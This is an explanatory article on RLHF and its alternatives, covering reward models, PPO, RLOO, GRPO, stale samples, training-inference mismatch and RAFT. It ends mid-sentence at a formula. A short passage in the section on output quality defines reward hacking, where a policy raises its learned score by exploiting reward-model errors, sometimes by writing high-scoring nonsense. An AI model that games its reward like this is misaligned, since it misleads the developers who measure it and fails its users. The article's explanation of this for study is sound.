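# Alternatives to reinforcement learning from human feedback: fine-tuning generative models on their own best-scoring outputs

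## Human feedback, reward models and the two ways to train on them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adapts a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, to what people want. Developers use it where quality is hard to define but easy to recognize, as when most people can pick the more helpful of two answers but nobody can write a formula for helpfulness. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score, then trains the model to produce outputs that score highly. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT in 2022, and it has since become one of a series of training steps known as post-training.

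The early systems raised the score with a policy-gradient algorithm, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the model after each batch of scored outputs. A simpler alternative is to sample several outputs for each prompt, keep the best and train the model to imitate them. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, proposed a version of this method because they considered reinforcement learning inefficient and unstable. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accepts that the alternatives are far simpler but holds that reinforcement learning still wins out in practice, while conceding that its advantage is hard to quantify.

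### Generative models and supervised fine-tuning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole output. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The action here is the complete output. An image generator is a policy in the same sense, although it usually produces all its pixels together and not one after another. Training a policy means shifting probability from some outputs to others.

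A language model fresh from pretraining on web text continues a prompt instead of answering it. Given a question about the capital of France, in Lambert's example, it may go on to ask about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this with a dataset $D$ of prompts and good answers. It minimizes

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

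which is maximum likelihood: it looks for the parameters under which the example answers are most probable. Developers normally leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to answer questions and not to write them.

Likelihood is an imperfect measure of quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the likelihood loss does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice between synonyms. It also pushes the model to imitate every example, including the poor ones. In addition, the model learns to continue human text during training but has to continue its own text in use. Fine-tuning on a model's own best outputs keeps the same loss but changes the examples. This removes much of the mismatch between human text and model text, and it removes the poor examples to the extent that the selection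 works.

### From comparisons to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the three-stage pipeline that became the standard form of RLHF. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors and started from the language model GPT-3.

1. Supervised fine-tuning: the contractors wrote model answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts.
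2. Reward modeling: the contractors ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model to predict their preferences.
3. Reinforcement learning: the policy answered 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and the algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the policy to raise the scores.

The contractors preferred outputs from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They also ranked models from the third stage above models that had gone through only the first.

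The reward model in the second stage is a language model whose last layer outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, in place of token probabilities. Its training data consist of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs. To learn scores from pairs, one needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ and dividing numerator and denominator by $e^{r_1}$ gives

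$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The difference between two scores is therefore the log odds of a preference. Maximum likelihood then supplies the loss. With $y_w$ for the output that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ for the other,

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

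Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on RLHF, compares two answers to the question of why the sky is blue. One explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other dismisses the question as just physics. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives them scores of 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer is $\sigma(1.5)$, or about 82 percent. If the labeler does choose it, the loss is $-\log 0.82$, about 0.20, and training widens the gap slightly. If the labeler chooses the second answer, the loss is about 1.70 and training narrows the gap with a gradient more than four times as large, because the update grows with the probability the model gave to the answer the labeler rejected.

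Scores of 102 and 100.5 would have led to the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Since both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine how scores compare between prompts. This makes ranking outputs within a prompt more reliable than ranking them across prompts, which is one reason Dong and colleagues treat each prompt separately.

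In the OpenAI project, the reward models predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would have. Two labelers agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who had supplied the training data 72.4 percent of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6 percent of the time. The models were still wrong on more than a quarter of the comparisons, and they had learned the preferences of a few dozen contractors.

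### The objective

With a reward in hand, the aim of the third stage is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own outputs. The second penalizes distance from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT model. This distance is measured by the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over outputs drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the policy often produces outputs that the reference model would almost never produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty is weighted against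 the reward. If the policy has made an output eight times as likely as it was under the reference model, the log ratio is about 2.1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty takes 0.21 off that output's reward.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason has become the usual one. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy that maximizes only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors.

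The exact solution to this problem is a policy that multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the reference model gives equal probability to the two earlier answers, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the best policy chooses the higher-scoring one 82 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$, about 95 percent at $\beta = 0.5$, and practically always at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0$ it returns only the top-scoring output for each prompt. Dong and colleagues started from that limiting case and made the penalty optional, subtracting it from each output's reward before ranking. The two approaches share the objective, but in practice they do not always give the penalty the same weight.

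Researchers disagree about what the penalty achieves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which a separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given KL distance the score was no higher than without a penalty. The effect resembled stopping the training early, although the result may be sensitive to the training settings. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty does reduce the damage at a given distance. Either way, the distance is a useful measure of how far training has moved the policy. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey, researchers commonly compare algorithms by how much reward each obtains at a fixed KL distance.

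### Verifiers

Tasks whose output a program can check don't need a reward model. Lambert gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20. A few lines of code extract the final answer, compare it with 77 and return a reward of 1 or 0. For a programming task, the verifier runs the model's code against known pairs of inputs and outputs, and either requires every test to pass or gives partial credit. The form of the objective doesn't change, and when the reward is 1 or 0, the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer.

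A verifier can replace the reward model here because people mainly want a solution to be correct, and correctness does not depend on taste. An explanation of opportunity cost has no comparable property to check. Verifiers also spare developers the cost of human comparisons and the errors of a learned score. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first to show how much models could gain from training on them. But verifiers miss some errors. A check on the final answer gives full reward to a correct result reached by faulty reasoning, and unit tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include.

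### Weighting every sample or imitating the best

The policy-gradient approach samples outputs from the current policy, scores them and changes the parameters to make each output more or less likely in proportion to its reward. Most versions first subtract a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt. Outputs that score above the baseline then become more likely and those below it less likely, so the model learns from bad samples as well as good ones. The samples have to come from the current policy or one very close to it, so generation and training alternate in short cycles. PPO, the algorithm in the OpenAI pipeline, is a policy-gradient method that also limits the size of each update.

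Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also begins by drawing outputs and scoring them, but it then runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on only the best ones. RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, keeps the best of several samples for each prompt and repeats the cycle with the improved model. Without a KL penalty, only the ranking matters, so doubling every reward would change nothing. The discarded outputs have no direct influence on training and lose probability only because the chosen ones gain it. Best-of-n sampling also draws and scores several outputs, but it returns the highest-scoring one to the user and leaves the model unchanged. It therefore needs extra samples every time the model is used, whereas rejection-sampling fine-tuning needs them only during training.

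Both approaches raise or lower the log-probability of sampled outputs, but they weight those outputs differently. For four outputs to one prompt with rewards of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the average reward is 0.425, and the weights are as follows.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Weight in a policy gradient, with the average as baseline | +0.275 | −0.125 | +0.075 | −0.225 |
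| Weight in fine-tuning on the best output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Efficiency, stability and output quality

Three standards matter in comparing the approaches: efficiency, stability and output quality. Efficiency covers the memory and computation that training needs and the number of outputs that the policy has to generate. A method can need less of one and more of another. Dong and colleagues count four models in memory at once for PPO and one for their own method, but a method that keeps one output in 32 has to generate 32 for every example it trains on. Training is stable if it reliably reaches a good result, without sudden collapses or long searches for workable settings. Output quality is assessed by a measure that was not used in training, such as human judgement or a separate benchmark. It includes the variety of the outputs and the model's performance on skills that the training did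 not target.

The training reward cannot serve as that measure, because both approaches search for outputs with high scores. Some of those outputs score highly because the reward model overrates them, and a harder search finds more of these. In the OpenAI pipeline, most of the comparisons came from SFT models, so the reward model's scores also become less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point. Raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. In severe cases, the policy writes nonsense that scores well.

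Human evaluations also need controls for factors such as length. Stiennon and colleagues found that their trained policies wrote longer summaries than the human-written references. After they corrected for length, the share of comparisons that their largest model won fell by about five percentage points, to roughly 65 percent. A model can also improve on the target task while getting worse on others. Ouyang and colleagues found that during RLHF, performance fell below GPT-3's on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They had to mix pretraining text back into the third stage to recover most of the loss.

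## How policy-gradient training works, what it costs and why it becomes unstable

A reward model can score a finished output, but the score alone does not show which way to move the policy's parameters. Ordinary training would find the direction by tracing the score back through every computation that produced it. Sampling prevents this, because a tiny change in the parameters either leaves a sampled token unchanged or swaps it for a different one. Policy-gradient methods instead differentiate the probabilities of the outputs, not the outputs themselves. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. PPO, RLOO and GRPO build on it.

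### The REINFORCE gradient

For a single prompt $x$, the expected reward is $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$, a sum over every possible output. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

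The last form is an average over the policy's own outputs, so averaging over a few sampled outputs gives an estimate of it. Each sample contributes the gradient that SFT would compute for it, multiplied by its reward. Because the reward is only a multiplier, it doesn't need to be differentiable and can come from a unit test as well as a neural network.

The KL penalty fits into the same formula. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, write it as a deduction from each output's reward:

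$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Since $R$ depends on $\theta$, differentiating the objective produces an extra term, $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$. This term is zero because the expectation equals $\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the gradient of the total probability, and the total probability is always one. The software can therefore treat $R$ as a fixed number. For the same reason, subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward does not change the average gradient, provided that $b$ does not depend on the sampled output.

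### Noise and baselines

Individual estimates of the gradient may be nearly useless even when their average is correct. Suppose a policy has one parameter, a logit $\theta$, and two possible answers. It gives the good answer with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)=0.1$ and the bad one otherwise. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p=0.9$ for the good answer and $-p=-0.1$ for the bad one. Multiplying the sampled answer's derivative by its reward gives a single-sample estimate of the gradient.

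| Rewards for the good and bad answer | Estimate from a good answer | Estimate from a bad answer | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 11 and 10 | 9.9 | −1.0 | 0.09 | 3.27 |
| Either pair, minus the average reward | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change which answer is better, and the mean gradient stays at 0.09. But nine out of ten samples now push the policy towards the bad answer, because its reward of 10 is positive, and the rare good sample has to offset them. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the mean takes about 900 samples with the original rewards and about 132,000 with the shifted ones. Subtracting the average reward reduces this to about 710 in both cases.

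Such offsets are common because the loss that trains a reward model does not determine the overall level of its scores for any one prompt. Policy-gradient methods therefore need a baseline in practice, and they differ mainly in how they get it. A running average of all rewards so far takes the least compute. PPO trains a second network to provide the baseline, while RLOO and GRPO compute it from other answers to the same prompt.

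### One step of PPO

REINFORCE uses each batch of samples for one update and gives every token in an output the same weight. PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2017, makes several updates with each batch and estimates a separate weight for each token.

At the start of each step, the policy answers a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability of every token it sampled. These probabilities come from the old policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, a snapshot that stays fixed for the rest of the step. The reward model then gives each finished answer a single score, and the reference model computes its own probability for every token. The software subtracts a penalty of $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{old}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each token's reward and adds the reward model's score to the last token's reward only.

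The critic supplies the baseline. From the prompt and the tokens so far, written $s_t$, it predicts the reward still to come, $V(s_t)$. After each token, the software compares the prediction before it with the reward for the token plus the next prediction:

$$\delta_t=R_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where the prediction after the last token counts as zero. It then combines these differences into an advantage, an estimate of how much better the token turned out than the critic had predicted:

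$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ the estimate depends on the critic's next prediction. At $\lambda=1$ the later predictions cancel, leaving the reward that actually followed minus $V(s_t)$. The table shows this calculation for a three-token answer with a score of 1.0 and $\beta=0.1$.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
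|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio to the reference model | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Reward including the penalty | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Advantage at $\lambda=0$ | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Advantage at $\lambda=1$ | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

Last come the updates. For each token, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

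The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for sampling from the old policy instead of the current one. At the first update every ratio is 1, so the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient weighted by the advantages. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio rises above 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. The clip only limits changes in the direction the advantage favors. If other updates raise the ratio of a token with a negative advantage to 5, the clip does not apply, and the token's gradient is multiplied by 5.

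PPO repeats such updates on portions of the batch and trains the critic to predict the observed rewards. It then discards the batch and generates a new one.

### Memory and running time

The memory that PPO's four networks need depends on the software. It is reasonable to assume 16 bytes per parameter for a trained network: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. A frozen network needs only the two bytes for each weight. If each network has 7 billion parameters, the policy and the critic, which are trained, take 112 GB each, and the frozen reference and reward models take 14 GB each. The total is 252 GB, against 112 GB for supervised fine-tuning. Neither figure includes activations, the intermediate results that the software stores for computing gradients. Systems that sample with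 separate software hold at least one more 14 GB copy of the policy, but any method that trains on fresh samples can need this extra memory.

The critic accounts for most of the extra memory, but generation usually takes most of the time. A model has to write an answer one token at a time, whereas the training software can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. For a 14-billion-parameter model trained using GRPO, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, *RollPacker* (2025) reports that generation took about 70 percent of each step, scoring 5 to 13 percent and training 21 to 23 percent. *EfficientRollout* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports nearly 70 percent for generation. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91 percent for a mathematics model and 84 percent for a coding model, rising above 95 percent when the limit on answer length was raised to 32,000 tokens or more.

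A few long answers cause much of the delay. In the *RollPacker* workloads, three quarters of the answers were at most about 750 to 1,100 tokens long, depending on the task, while the longest reached 16,000. Processors that finished their short answers sat idle until the last long one was done.

Updates take a larger share of training time in some newer workloads. In *psRL*, Yu, Mo and colleagues (2026) timed the training of agents that search the web, shop online or act in simulated environments. When each complete run served as one training example, generation took 53 to 72 percent of the time and updates took 19 to 32 percent. Newer schemes split a run into steps or branch it into a tree, which produces many overlapping examples with little extra generation. With these schemes, updates took as much as 40 to 58 percent of the time.

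These shares limit how much time a simpler loss function can save. In the *RollPacker* setting, a method that drew the same number of samples and trained on them instantly would shorten the run by less than a quarter. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can still save memory and engineering effort, but large time savings would require fewer or shorter samples.

### Reward scale and critic error

Policy gradients weight samples by differences in reward, so the scale of the reward affects training. If every score doubles while $\beta$ stays the same, the KL penalty loses half its relative weight and the gradient doubles. Adam cancels a constant factor like this because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, but it cannot correct for differences between prompts. A prompt whose answers score between −5 and 5 will dominate one whose answers score between 0.4 and 0.6, even if the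 reward model ranks both sets equally well. Most implementations normalize rewards or advantages for this reason. RAFT without a penalty avoids the problem because it uses only the ranking.

Errors in the critic do more harm at low values of $\lambda$. Suppose the critic in the three-token example predicts 0.9 instead of 0.6 before token 2. At $\lambda=0$, the advantage of token 1 rises from 0.08 to 0.38 and that of token 2 falls from 0.21 to −0.09, so training would make token 2 less likely even though the answer and its score have not changed. At $\lambda=1$, the advantage of token 1 stays at 0.44 and that of token 2 is still positive, at 0.06. In this case the wrong prediction is used only as a baseline, so it adds noise but leaves the average gradient correct.

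A low $\lambda$ replaces noisy rewards with smoother predictions but introduces bias. Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether this trade is worthwhile for language models. They trained Meta's Llama-7B with PPO on dialogue data from Anthropic and set $\lambda$ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at $\lambda=1$, the unbiased setting, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ fell. They argue that after pretraining and SFT, a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position. This makes gradient estimates less noisy than in the games and robotics tasks for which researchers developed these techniques, so there is too little noise to remove to be worth the bias.

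They also tested whether estimating a value for each token helps. They compared plain REINFORCE, which treats the whole answer as one action and uses a running average as its baseline, with a per-token policy gradient that used a trained critic as its baseline. GPT-4 judged the outputs in place of humans. REINFORCE won 70.7 percent of comparisons with reference summaries, and the per-token version won 70.4 percent. On dialogue, REINFORCE won 37.9 percent to the per-token version's 36.4 percent with one base model, and 55.3 to 52.3 percent with another. The critic did not improve results in these tests, where the only real reward came at the end of the answer. It might help more in tasks that reward intermediate steps, which the experiments did not include.

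Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, came to a similar view from experience. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, they left critics out of their work because they had found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain reliable ones by a general method, but they give no measurements of critic error to support this judgement.

### RLOO and GRPO

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, replaces the critic with the other samples for the same prompt. It draws $k$ outputs and estimates the gradient as

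$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Each output's baseline is the average reward of the others. Leaving out the output's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that output, as the derivation requires. Including it would multiply the average gradient by $(k-1)/k$, which is harmless in itself because a higher learning rate can compensate for it.

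GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, became popular after DeepSeek used it to train R1. It subtracts the average of the whole group of $n$ outputs and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

Every token of output $i$ receives this advantage, and the rest follows PPO's clipped objective, averaged over the tokens of each output and then over the group:

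$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

For the four outputs in the earlier comparison of weights, the two methods give:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| RLOO | +0.37 | −0.17 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| GRPO | +1.43 | −0.65 | +0.39 | −1.17 |

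Dividing by the standard deviation puts rewards from different prompts on a common scale, but it also changes what the algorithm optimizes. With 16 samples and rewards of 1 or 0, a correct answer has an advantage of 3.9 if it is the only correct one and 1.0 if half the group is correct, so difficult prompts gain weight. The practical benefit seems small. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that the division added little once they had removed prompts whose answers were all correct or all wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that dividing by length left training stable but lowered the final performance, which they attribute to the bias it introduces.

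Both methods remove the critic, along with its memory use, training and settings, but they need several samples for every prompt. The policy also learns nothing from a group of samples whose rewards are all equal. If the policy solves a problem 1 percent of the time, all 16 samples in a group will fail in about 85 percent of cases.

### Stale samples and the dispute over clipping

More processors can generate more answers at once but cannot make a single long answer finish much sooner. Developers therefore sample a large batch and take several updates from it. After the first update, the samples are stale because they come from an older policy. The exact correction multiplies each output's gradient by the output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. That ratio is a product over all tokens, so small changes compound quickly. If each of 1,000 tokens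 has become 1 percent more likely, the ratio is about 21,000.

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by correcting each token separately. Zheng and colleagues worked out when this is legitimate. If the ratio for token $t$ is $1+\delta_t$ and every $\delta_t$ is small, then

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t,$$

and the token-by-token objective has nearly the same gradient as the exact one. Once the policies move apart, the neglected terms grow and the update no longer follows the expected reward. Clipping helps to keep them close.

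Ahmadian and colleagues doubted that language models need clipping. In their PPO runs, it affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average. Performance rose slightly when they switched clipping off and then removed the ratio altogether. But Xiong and colleagues found that clipping helped on mathematics problems with a verifier. When they added probability ratios to RAFT, the result was worse than plain RAFT without clipping and better with it. They suggest that clipping matters even if it is rare, because it acts where a ratio has moved far from 1. RAFT may be especially vulnerable to such ratios because all its training examples have positive weight. The gradient of a ratio is proportional to the ratio itself, so a token that becomes more likely also gains influence on the next update.

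Much of the disagreement about clipping comes from how often developers reuse each batch. Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 4,096 mathematics problems and varied the number of updates per batch. With one update, the samples are fresh and there is nothing to clip. A basic policy gradient then gave the most stable training, provided that it included a correction for the sampling software. With two or four updates, runs without clipping collapsed early. Ahmadian and colleagues took their low clipping rate as a sign that their policy changed slowly between batches, which makes their experiments similar to the one-update case. Answer length may also matter, because a longer answer has more chances to produce an extreme ratio. Ahmadian and colleagues used a context of 512 tokens, while Xiong and colleagues allowed answers of 4,096 tokens and Zheng and colleagues allowed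 32,768. Clipping looks dispensable for short answers and fresh samples, but the evidence does not support dropping it when developers reuse large batches of long answers.

### Mismatch between sampling and training software

Even a batch used for a single update may not come from the policy being trained. Large projects sample with an inference engine, which is software built for fast generation, and compute gradients with a separate training engine. Both load the same parameters, but they add and round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a rounding difference can change which sub-networks the model selects.

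*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether such small differences matter. The researchers built an inference engine, VeXact, whose probabilities are bit-for-bit identical to the training engine's. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with REINFORCE, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a widely used inference engine. REINFORCE makes one update per batch and has no clipping, so the mismatch was the only difference between the runs. The vLLM run improved until step 280, then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

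GRPO did not prevent the problem. It needs the old policy's probabilities for its ratios, and developers can either recompute them with the training engine or use those that the inference engine recorded. In tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665. With recorded probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 but did not reach zero, while with VeXact it stayed near 0.93. Recorded probabilities make the ratio correct, but the gradient still improves the policy as the training engine computes it, and the gain may not carry over to the inference engine. In a small check on the first ten steps of training, 17.3 percent of token probabilities moved opposite to their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

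The simplest of several proposed remedies is to change the number format. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to BF16, the usual 16-bit format, which covers a very wide range of values but stores each with only 7 fraction bits. The older FP16 format has 10, so its rounding steps are eight times finer. They collected 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model already solved 20 to 80 percent of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach a perfect score on them. GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73 percent in one software framework and 84 percent in another before declining, while training in FP16 reached 99 percent. FP16 also helped a mixture-of-experts model and a 14-billion-parameter model, though Qi and colleagues caution that its narrower range could cause overflow in extremely large models.

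Another remedy keeps the mismatch and reweights each token by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities. Zheng and colleagues found this essential in a deliberately hard test where the inference engine used only 8-bit numbers. Without it, even training on fresh samples collapsed rapidly, and the policy's entropy dropped sharply. But exact reweighting also adds noise, because a token on which the engines disagree strongly can receive an enormous weight. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used measurements on a trained model to calculate an upper limit for the error of the gradient estimate. The limit was more than twenty times as high with exact reweighting as with none.

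Practical versions therefore cap the weights, which introduces some bias. A fixed cap mainly affects tokens that the policy gave low probability, since the same numerical disturbance changes their ratios most. Yu and colleagues tighten the cap as the token's probability rises, which gave the best average on five mathematics benchmarks for each of three models. In the VeXact experiments, capping token weights and rejecting whole answers with too much accumulated mismatch came close to the run without mismatch. Such corrections can need an extra pass through the model. Qi and colleagues put this at about 25 percent of training computation, which would be 5 or 6 percent of the whole run if training takes the share that *RollPacker* reports.

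Routing replay, a remedy specific to mixture-of-experts models, makes the training engine reuse an earlier choice of sub-networks. Zheng and colleagues needed both routing replay and clipping whenever they took several updates per batch. Routing replay brought no gain with fresh samples, probably because it trains a slightly different policy from the one in use.

Rounding may not fully explain the mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes as training proceeds, and that halving the learning rate at intervals keeps it at a safe level. The measurements of Qi and colleagues are consistent with this. In their runs, the mismatch grew before every collapse and stayed bounded when training was stable. Rounding errors seem to create the mismatch and the updates then amplify it, so higher numerical precision and smaller updates can both help.

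### Which complaints still apply to PPO's successors

Memory is now a much weaker objection to policy-gradient training. Under the assumptions above, RLOO and GRPO with a reward model need 140 GB for a 7-billion-parameter policy, compared with 252 GB for PPO and 112 GB for supervised fine-tuning. Replacing the reward model with a verifier reduces this to 126 GB. If developers also drop the KL penalty, they no longer need the reference model, and only the policy stays in memory.

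Training without a critic still takes compute to generate samples, as does fine-tuning on the best-scoring samples. Tuning is easier without the critic's settings, but developers still have to choose the learning rate, the number of samples per prompt, the number of updates per batch and the clipping range.

Instability is still a valid complaint about policy-gradient training, but its main documented causes are no longer specific to PPO. The recent collapses happened in REINFORCE and GRPO, without a critic, and came from stale samples and mismatched software. Developers can now prevent many of them, but only if they understand number formats and inference engines in more depth than supervised fine-tuning requires. Plain fine-tuning on selected samples avoids errors in probability ratios because its loss uses only the text of the chosen outputs. The inference engine still generates those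 outputs, however, and neither Qi and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning under the conditions that made the other methods collapse.

Their results also make algorithms harder to compare. Under FP16, Qi and colleagues found little difference between the policy-gradient variants, which had differed widely under BF16. Zheng and colleagues found that stable runs reached similar peaks whether or not they reused their samples. A published gap between two methods may therefore reflect how well each tolerates a particular software setup rather than how well it learns from rewards.

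## How fine-tuning on selected samples works

Fine-tuning on selected samples replaces the policy gradient with a filter and the ordinary SFT loss. The method is usually called rejection sampling, a term from statistics for drawing from a simple distribution and discarding some of the draws so that the rest follow a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Here the draws come from the current policy, and the reward determines which ones are kept. Lambert describes the method as one of the most widely used and least documented in the field, with no standard implementation. RAFT is a good place to start because Dong and colleagues specified each step and tested most of the settings.

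### RAFT step by step

Each round of RAFT has three steps:

1. Sampling: the software draws a batch of prompts, and the current policy writes $n$ outputs for each. A temperature setting controls how varied they are, since a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance.
2. Selection: the reward model scores every output, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tuning: the policy trains on the outputs that remain, and the next round starts from the result.

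For a batch of prompts $D_t$ in round $t$, the selected output and the loss are

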